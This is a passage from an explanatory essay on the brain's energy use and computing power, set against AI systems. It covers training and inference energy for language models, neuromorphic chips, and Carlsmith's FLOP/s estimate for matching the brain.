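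*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised those shares. The original budget relied on measurements from the squid giant axon, where a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium it needs. Newer measurements in mammals' cortical neurons gave 1.24 times the minimum. The share for spikes fell to 21%, and the share for currents in receiving cells rose to 50%.

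This seems to contradict Levy and Calvert. What they call computation is roughly the currents in receiving cells, and they estimate that it takes about 3% of the energy used for computation and communication combined. Much of the difference comes from how often neurons fire, as Lennie's budget for the human brain helps show.

Lennie scaled Attwell and Laughlin's costs up to the larger human neuron and asked how many spikes the energy supply could support. He estimated that the neocortex makes 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute and that ion pumps use half of them, 1.7 × 10²¹. Most of that, 1.3 × 10²¹, keeps cells electrically charged while they are at rest. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain for spikes and the currents they cause. With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons and a cost of 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules per spike, that gives

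average firing rate = 3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or about one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

The rate is uncertain because Lennie found it by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. If the pumps used 40% of the ATP instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. With generous assumptions throughout, he got 0.94. He also used the squid figure, so spikes probably use less energy than he thought and the brain can sustain more of them. Later estimates from magnetic resonance measurements were around one per second. But the rate can't be very high, because even under Lennie's generous assumptions, an average of 3.1 spikes per second would take more energy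 than the whole brain normally uses.

At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, the currents in receiving cells would use about 0.3 of the 4.5 watts the neocortex gets from ATP, if each ATP molecule supplies about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is three times Levy and Calvert's figure for computation but still a small share of the total. The rodent budgets give these currents a much larger share because they are based on 25 times as many spikes, and each spike sets off currents in thousands of other cells.

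### The cost of staying alive

A neuron also uses energy when it is neither sending nor receiving. According to Jamadar and colleagues, signalling accounts for about 70% of the energy used in grey matter but 18% in white matter, the long fibres that connect different parts of the brain. White matter uses most of its energy to keep cells charged.

In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) measured some of the other uses of energy by blocking one process at a time in slices of young rats' brains and recording how much less oxygen the tissue used. Renewing one part of the cells' internal scaffolding accounted for 25% of oxygen use, and renewing another part accounted for 22%. Making fats accounted for another 18%, while making proteins used little.

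A machine wouldn't have to renew any scaffolding, but we can't subtract all the upkeep from the brain's energy use when comparing the two. When an animal learns, its synapses change shape by rebuilding that same scaffolding, so some of the energy that seems to go to maintenance may be needed for memory.

### Rest, effort and childhood

Demanding tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5%, according to Jamadar and colleagues' review. In *The restless brain*, the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle credits Louis Sokoloff, Kety and their colleagues with noticing more than half a century earlier that tasks barely change the brain's energy use. Sokoloff's team had people do mental arithmetic and found no measurable rise in the oxygen their brains used.

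Energy use changes more in particular regions than in the brain as a whole. Lennie cites scans showing that the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness to a flickering pattern. Meanwhile, as Jamadar and colleagues describe, activity falls in a set of regions that are most active when people aren't concentrating on anything in particular. The difference between regional and total energy use may explain some of the disagreement that *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes between researchers who think mental effort uses almost no extra energy and those who point to animals whose glucose runs low in the active regions. Both can be right if one group is talking about the whole brain and the other about a small part of it.

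So the 5% is a poor measure of the energy a thought requires. A person solving an equation also relies on neurons being charged and ready to fire, and on memories the brain maintained overnight. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that constant background activity lets the brain respond quickly with little extra energy, and that a quieter brain would be slower to start. Attributing all 17 watts to the equation would be equally misleading, since the same energy keeps the person breathing and upright.

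Children's brains take a far larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do. In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined PET scans with measurements of brain size and found that the brain's demand peaks at around age five. At that age it takes up glucose equivalent to about 66% of the energy the body uses at rest, and 43% of what the child needs in a day. They also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains need the most glucose. Older figures in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* put the share at 87% in newborns and 44% at five, so the timing of the peak depends on the data. Good data are scarce because, as *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* explains, doctors can't ethically give healthy children radioactive tracers just to obtain normal values. Most of the children scanned had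 epilepsy or another suspected problem.

The demand is high partly because a child's cortex has more synapses than an adult's. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) compared several species and found that the energy used per synapse stays nearly constant as an animal grows up, even while the number of synapses rises and falls.

A five-year-old's body uses roughly 45 watts at rest, so Kuzawa's peak corresponds to about 30 watts of glucose, 50% more than in an adult, though a growing brain turns some of that glucose into new tissue. A steady 20 watts is therefore the wrong assumption for estimating the energy that goes into raising a person. Even at 30 watts throughout, the brain would use less than 5 megawatt-hours over 18 years.

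### From watts to operations

Some writers have tried to work out from the brain's power how much it computes. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) describes how the computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in 1989. He assumed that the brain had 10 watts to spend on signals. A spike in an insulated axon jumps between gaps in the insulation, and he put the cost of each jump at 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules:

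10 / (5 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

Merkle thought this was about the same as the number of synaptic operations, and he estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The number of operations the brain performs per second depends on which event counts as an operation. The same paper puts one synaptic transmission at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules and one spike, with all its effects, at about 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing Merkle's 10 watts by these figures gives 10¹⁵ transmissions or 10¹¹ spikes per second, a ten-thousandfold difference for the same power. Under Levy and Calvert's definition, Merkle's jumps wouldn't count as computation, because they only carry a signal from one place to another.

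The 20 watts are therefore best understood as the power it takes to run a living adult brain. The energy a single thought uses and the number of operations behind it both depend on what one counts.

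## The energy an AI system uses, compared with a person's

On 20 February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked Sam Altman about the electricity that AI consumes. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (2026). Altman cited twenty years of life, the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. According to Tom's Hardware, he called the usual comparisons between AI and human thought "unfair". He thought a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it, and that AI had "probably" already caught up in energy efficiency on that measure.

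MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark. Sridhar Vembu, who co-founded the software company Zoho, wrote that he didn't want a world in which people equate technology with human beings, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT boss criticized after controversial AI efficiency comments*. His objection is moral, and someone could share it while accepting Altman's arithmetic. Business Today (2026) reported that Altman conceded that AI's total energy use, as opposed to its use per query, is a fair concern.

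### One person and one training run

Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, a brain that runs on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, and a whole body that runs on 100 watts uses 17.5. The larger figure fits Altman's remark better because he counted all the food a person eats.

As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on a steady 100 megawatts:

100 megawatts × 100 days × 24 hours = 240,000 megawatt-hours, or 240 gigawatt-hours

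This much energy would feed about 13,700 people until they turned twenty, or run 68,000 brains for twenty years. The example is realistic in size, because Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* reports that the largest training runs now draw more than 100 megawatts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the energy for a real model, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Its researchers started from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. They multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training rarely draw their maximum:

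246 million × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kilowatt-hours, or 310 gigawatt-hours

The number of chip-hours is the least certain part of the estimate, because it depends on vague public statements by xAI. If the estimate is right, the training run used as much energy as 17,700 human bodies or 88,000 human brains use in twenty years.

These ratios shrink if the energy used to raise a person includes more than food. The United States uses about 81 megawatt-hours of energy per person each year, including heating, transport, industry and electricity. Over twenty years, that comes to about 1,600 megawatt-hours, so training Grok 4 took as much energy as raising only about 190 Americans.

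But if we count more of the energy behind a person's abilities, we should do the same for the model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, explains that the final training run follows many experiments and abandoned models. At the three developers for which Epoch AI has figures, the final run took less than a quarter of the computation spent on research and development. If xAI was similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours.

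Altman's appeal to evolution has the same difficulty. If 100 billion people lived for an average of thirty years and used 100 watts each, they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours in total. That is roughly 330 megawatt-hours for each of the 8 billion people alive today, nearly twenty times the food energy of one upbringing. But language models learn from text that some of those people wrote and run on machines that others designed, so a comparison that counts the ancestors' energy for the person has to count it for the model too.

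### Dividing the training among users

Each person has to be educated separately, but a developer can copy a trained model onto thousands of servers, so many users share the energy used to train it. For Grok 4, which took 310 gigawatt-hours to train, each user's share falls below one person's 17.5 megawatt-hours once there are about 17,700 users. With a million users, each share would be 310 kilowatt-hours, which a human body uses in about four months. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If a model with that many users took as much energy to train as Grok 4, each user's share would be 310 watt-hours, which a body uses in about three hours.

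This makes Altman's remark about training reasonable for a popular model, but dividing the training energy by the number of users is crude, because someone who asks a chatbot for three recipes a week doesn't get the equivalent of a twenty-year-old's working time. Developers also replace their models often, while a person may use the same education for forty years. Forty training runs of Grok 4's size would use only about 12 kilowatt-hours for each of a billion users. But the runs would grow, because the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

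### Six joules a word

Altman's other claim was about using a model after its training. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, tested a version of it by estimating how much energy people and language models use per word. (A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is the multiplication and addition that neural networks perform most often.) People in conversation speak at about 200 words a minute, so for a 20-watt brain:

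20 joules per second ÷ (200 ÷ 60) words per second = 6 joules per word

Most people speak at between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 12 to 4 joules.

Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of the energy per token for 12 language models on Nvidia's data-centre chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do. His assumption overstates the models' energy use, since ordinary English needs only about 1.3 tokens per word.

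The result depends heavily on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and this takes a lot of energy. A chip that serves many requests can fetch the parameters once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the saving with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ m + k / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to fetch the parameters, and m is the energy that each additional request requires. If the batch contains only one request, all of k counts toward that request. A brain doesn't need batching, because its synapses store and process information in the same place.

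Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how much this matters. They ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a server with two Nvidia chips and recorded the whole machine's power use. The table converts their results from tokens to words at 1.3 tokens per word, which is only a rough guide for mathematics and code.

| Work | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
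| Chatting with many users, up to about 20 at once | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| Solving mathematics problems one at a time | 29.8 | 39 |
| Fixing software one task at a time | 58.4 | 76 |
| A person talking, by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate | – | 6 |

The same model on the same server can therefore use a fifth of the speaker's energy per word or more than ten times as much. Batching is one cause of the difference. In the software tasks, the model also had to process a growing record of its own work, and the server kept drawing power while it waited for programs to run.

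The comparison also depends on which equipment is measured. Olin-Ammentorp used measurements of only the main chips, and Luo and colleagues found that such measurements leave out 41–45% of a server's energy. Cooling and idle machines use more energy on top of that. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant in 2025, but 0.10 when it counted only the active chips.

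Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's entire 20 watts as energy used for speech, arguing that the brain's other work isn't optional and so belongs in the total. A harder problem is that words differ in how much thought they take. "Nice weather today" and the last line of a proof might contain the same number of words, and a large model may use more energy than a small one to produce a better line. Measuring energy per word also makes a long answer look more efficient than a short one that took the same energy.

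### Long reasoning

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Luo and colleagues tested their model on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Switching this reasoning on increased the model's output from about 6,000 to about 10,500 tokens per problem, and the server's energy use from 178 to 313 kilojoules per problem. The energy per token barely changed, so the extra length accounts for nearly all the extra energy.

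Students taking this examination have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At 20 watts, a student's brain uses about 14 kilojoules in that time, less than a twentieth of what the server used with reasoning on. But if the server could produce the same 10,500 tokens at its best batched rate of 0.92 joules per token, it would use about 10 kilojoules. Long answers take more memory, which makes large batches harder, so the real figure for a busy service would probably be higher. Both calculations assume that the student and the model get the answer right.

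### From a chat message to a coding task

Measuring whole tasks avoids the trouble with counting words. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the whole server and the building's cooling. For a short chat answer, the middle estimate is 0.34 watt-hours, and five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. Altman gave the same figure for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025, but didn't explain how OpenAI had arrived at it. An older estimate of 3 watt-hours still circulates. Epoch AI found it too high, mainly because it was based on much longer answers than chatbots usually give.

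The next table shows how long a brain or a body could run on the energy of each task.

| Task | Energy | A brain at 20 watts | A body at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 watt-hours | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning (Bahi) | 4.7 watt-hours | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 watt-hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Coding task without batching (Luo and colleagues) | 830 watt-hours | 42 hours | 8 hours |

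Altman's "probably" is fair for short answers. Someone who needs five minutes to explain how a mortgage works uses about 1.7 watt-hours in the brain alone, five times as much as the chatbot uses. The evidence is weaker for long reasoning, because nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's figure come from a single modelling study, and the estimates range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours.

Energy use is least certain for agents, which carry out a task over many steps with the help of other programs. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a 2026 review, describes it as largely unexplored. Analysts calculated Bahi's figure of 150 watt-hours by multiplying the number of tokens by an assumed energy per token. Luo and colleagues measured the energy their agents used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but their server worked on one task at a time. When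 OpenAI published the set in 2024, its reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour each for about nine in ten of the problems. In an hour, the engineer's body uses 100 watt-hours, not counting the electricity used by the computer.

Failed attempts also use energy, so *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) divides the energy of all attempts by the number of tasks completed. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time uses 300 watt-hours per completed task. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) reports that Panigrahy and Tyagi, using a similar measure, found that agents used about four times as much energy per achieved goal as a single call to a model on the same tasks. Agents used less energy than the single call when they could call another program instead of writing a long text.

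Answers that each use little energy can still add up to a large total, as Altman acknowledged. If a billion people each ask for ten short answers a day, the average power is about 0.14 gigawatts. If each gives a coding agent one task a day, the average is more than 6 gigawatts. AI computing as a whole drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, while the brains of all 8 billion people run on about 160 gigawatts.

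### Writing a page

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (2024), Bill Tomlinson and colleagues compared the emissions from a person and an AI writing a page of text. They assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. They attributed to the page 50 minutes' worth of the writer's annual carbon emissions, which is about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide for a US resident and 180 grams for a resident of India. On this basis, AI emitted between 130 and 1,500 times less per page.

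Critics object to counting a person's whole footprint, because the writer still heats her home, eats and drives when a chatbot writes the page. Her emissions fall only if she does something less polluting with the time saved. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out rebound effects, in which people use a process more because it has become cheaper, and social effects such as lost jobs.

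The gap is much smaller if we count only the energy used by the writer's body or brain. In 50 minutes, her body uses 83 watt-hours and her brain 17. If concentrating raises the brain's energy use by 5%, as Jamadar and colleagues estimated, writing the page takes about 0.8 watt-hours of extra energy. A chatbot's page is roughly as long as a short answer, which takes 0.34 watt-hours. The writer's body therefore uses about 240 times as much energy as the chatbot, her brain about 50 times as much, and the extra concentration just over twice as much.

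The writer's computer uses more energy than her brain. A laptop drawing 75 watts, the figure Tomlinson and colleagues used, uses about 62 watt-hours in 50 minutes. If she spends ten minutes asking the chatbot for the page and correcting it, the laptop uses more than 12 watt-hours, about 37 times as much as the chatbot. Most of the saving would then come from running the laptop for less time.

### Accuracy per watt

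Efficiency figures that don't compare AI with people can also mislead in this debate. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's average accuracy on a set of questions by the average power it draws while answering. They tested models small enough to run on a personal computer and found that the best combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold on this measure between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

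Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. Suppose a person with a 20-watt brain and a chip drawing 500 watts both get 80% of the questions right, but the person takes 100 seconds per question and the chip takes one. The person has 25 times the accuracy per watt. But the person uses 2,000 joules per question and the chip uses 500, so the chip has four times the accuracy per joule. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold over the two years because newer chips also answer faster. Their readings cover only the chip or its graphics processor, so a comparison with people should also include the energy used by the rest of the computer.

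### Chips modelled on the brain

Engineers design neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nervous tissue, to use less energy moving data than ordinary chips do. They place memory next to the computing circuits. The artificial neurons communicate by spikes, so parts of the chip that receive no spikes do little work. Some of these chips can also adjust their connections while running.

Intel announced Hala Point, then the largest neuromorphic computer, in April 2024 and supplied it to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips hold up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and together draw at most 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 75 of these machines and nearly 200 kilowatts. Matching its synapses would take 780 to 7,800 machines and 2 to 20 megawatts. These power figures overstate the difference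 in energy for the same activity, since Intel says the system can run all its neurons up to 20 times faster than a brain. Its neurons, however, are much simpler than living ones.

Hala Point looks as efficient as the brain if one of its operations is counted as one synaptic event. Intel claims more than 15 trillion operations per joule on conventional neural networks. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule, assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second. He adds that some ordinary AI chips reach the lower end of that range when they use low-precision numbers. But Intel is counting arithmetic operations on 8-bit numbers, and nobody knows how many of those it would take to do what a synapse does.

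Tests on the same task are more informative, and the results vary with the task. Peter Blouw and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise a spoken phrase and ran it on Intel's earlier Loihi chip and several others. Loihi used about a hundred times less energy per recognition than a graphics processor, with nearly the same accuracy. It used about five times less than a small chip built for low-power neural networks. These figures exclude the power the chips draw when idle, and the graphics processor handled one input at a time, which is inefficient for that kind of chip.

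Mike Davies and his colleagues at Intel reviewed many such results in 2021. They found that conventional networks that pass signals in one direction benefited modestly, if at all, while some networks designed around sparse, precisely timed spikes used orders of magnitude less energy. The evidence for language models is still preliminary. Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2 and reported that it used about half the energy of comparable models on a small graphics processor. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and companies process requests to them in batches, so we can't infer from this result how much energy a neuromorphic data centre would save.

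Olin-Ammentorp thinks engineers should stop concentrating on more energy-efficient arithmetic, where the chip industry is already improving fast. He sees more promise in copying the brain's dense memory and its ability to learn as it works.

### Where a large gap remains

Training one AI system takes far more energy than one person uses to learn. Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, which is 88,000 times what a brain uses in twenty years, and that total is the same however many people use the system. Once trained, an AI system doesn't always use more energy than a person. A chatbot serving many users at once answers short questions with less energy than a person does, but an agent working alone on a server can use far more.

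Much of the gap in training energy seems to come from the amount of text. By the formula for training computation, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million extra tokens about a new job would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A one-kilowatt chip running at 40% of its rated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would finish in about four hours and use about 4 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. A person reading the same text at 200 words a minute would need 640 hours, and their brain would use about 13 kilowatt-hours in that time. So the model doesn't need more energy per word, at least at this size. Dwarkesh estimates that developers train frontier models on 50,000 to 500,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood, and the 88,000-fold gap in energy falls within that range.

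This also makes learning on the job harder to judge than people who cite the brain's efficiency often suggest. Extra training may use only a few kilowatt-hours, but it doesn't reliably teach a model what a new employee learns in four months, and it can damage skills the model already had. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the brain changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, and nobody has found an equally selective and effective way to update a large language model.

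Developers can avoid retraining a model by putting the relevant documents in its input each time. In Bahi's database, the only estimate for an input of about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, is 40 watt-hours, which would run a brain for two hours. Storing and reusing the results of earlier processing reduces the energy needed to process the same documents again. An employee who has learned the material can use it the next morning without rereading it. However, nobody has yet measured and compared the energy a person and a model use to learn the same job to the same standard.

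## Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

We can't tell from the brain's energy use how much computation a machine would need to do the same work. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, investigated that question for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to judge when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) concludes that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

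Carlsmith put the probability that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times the first figure, at under 10%. He asks readers to treat all his numbers as tentative.

### What the estimate measures

The 10¹⁵ figure is probably enough computation to match the brain, but the minimum may be much lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains the difference with the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge is brick, she can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need half as many. If it is steel, no number of bricks is "equivalent" to it, though she could still work out how many would do the same job. The brain is more like the steel bridge. Multiplying two large numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer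 needs only a single FLOP.

Carlsmith defines a task as turning certain inputs into certain outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. He leaves consciousness aside and assumes that an ordinary computer can do such tasks in principle. Penrose rejects that assumption, so Carlsmith's estimate can't be used as an argument against him.

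The condition about software is hard to meet. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power is not the main obstacle. Even at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the highest single-neuron figure that Carlsmith works out in detail, the worm would need only 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of what one high-end chip can do.

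Carlsmith used four methods, which start from different facts about the brain.

| Method | Starting point | Result for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The signals that pass between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Functional | A part of the brain whose job a computer can do | 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Limit | The brain's power and the physics of erasing information | At most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second |
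| Communication | The traffic of signals between neurons | 10¹⁶ to a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. It assumes that what happens inside a cell affects a task only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

The calculation starts with the number of times per second that a spike arrives at a synapse:

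(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

Carlsmith based his estimate of the firing rate mainly on energy budgets such as Lennie's. Many earlier estimates assumed rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. He thinks 100 is too high, and an average of 10 would raise the top of his range tenfold.

In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes one FLOP. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can represent this by adding one number to another. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

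Real synapses are more complicated. They release their chemical signal only some of the time, and its effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for the shape of that response. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per arrival covers this and leaves some room for other complications:

(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

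This calculation counts operations only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With a thousand steps per second, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per synapse per step. Carlsmith thinks a well-designed machine could avoid the unnecessary updates, but he acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on whether they are counted.

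### When a neuron fires

A machine also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take as much computation as the synapses do, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. A model may have to recalculate a neuron's state a thousand times per second, while the neuron fires only once every one to ten seconds. The table gives the computation that some models need for 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith's rounded count for the brain.

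| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in many artificial networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| A deep network that imitates a detailed simulation | 2 × 10⁷ every millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |

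Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin and Huxley's equations already contain more detail than a machine would need, so he uses 10¹⁷ as his upper figure. He points to simpler models that predict the firing of real neurons fairly well. In one comparison, such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main type of cell in the cortex. But the researchers injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the branches where a neuron normally receives its signals.

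Those branches, the dendrites, are the largest source of uncertainty about firing. They can combine signals in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body, and some produce spikes of their own. Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that their tree shape limits the extra computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and deciding how strongly to respond to the sum takes 10. Without dendrites, the model takes

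1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and respond separately, and the cell body then combines the ten results, it takes

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The second model can do more interesting things with only 11% more computation. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold. But both models add up all their inputs at every step, whereas Carlsmith's budget for synapses counts only arriving spikes. Compared with that budget, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could increase the computation a hundredfold or more.

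### A deep network to imitate one neuron

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the best-known evidence for a much higher figure. Carlsmith had used an earlier version of their paper. They took a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, sent it random patterns of input through more than a thousand synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. A network with seven layers succeeded. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, whose currents are long-lasting and depend on the cell's voltage, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

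Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The whole brain, with one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons, would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

He took this as a sign, though not strong evidence, that neurons may be more complicated than the simple models assume. The network imitates a simulation, and nobody knows how much of the simulated detail matters to the brain's work. A system can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which a supercomputer may struggle to predict but which can't run the supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a more direct test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

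Beniaguev's team also expected that a smaller network might be enough, and later work supports them. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with slowly fading internal memories. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the earlier network had needed millions. At two operations per parameter every millisecond, that comes to about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain, which is a thousandth of what the earlier network implies but still above Carlsmith's range.

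### Learning, glia and slow chemistry

A machine that matches the brain also has to learn, and nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, which leaves his overall range unchanged. One simple rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Learning by the gradient methods common in AI roughly doubles the computation a network needs. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the gates that let charged particles into a cell. This would take more computation, because a brain has far more ion channels than synapses.

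Some changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each change took a very large number of operations, the total would be small compared with the 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift through the space between cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them, and a packet affects a whole group of cells. Modelling neuropeptides therefore probably adds little to the computation, even though they can change how entire circuits behave. The neuroscientist Eve Marder cautioned that slow and fast processes interact, and that researchers separate them partly because of experimental and computational limits.

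Glia might matter more. In zebrafish, a type of glial cell called an astrocyte appears to accumulate evidence that the animal's movements are achieving nothing, and then makes it stop trying. But the brain has only about as many glia as neurons, contrary to an old claim that it has ten times as many. If each glial cell required as much computation as a neuron, glia would roughly double the total, a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He thinks it would be odd for cells that use so little of the brain's energy to do most of its computing.

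Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, might require more computation than their small number suggests. A model may have to update them every millisecond, a thousand times as often as a chemical synapse that receives one spike per second. If so, they could take up most of the computation unless they are at least a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith left them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as less important.

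### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids these questions about cells by starting with a job that a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it in 1988 to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and movement, and he knew from his work on robot vision that each detection takes a computer about 100 calculations. At ten detections per second for each fibre, that gives

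10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain.

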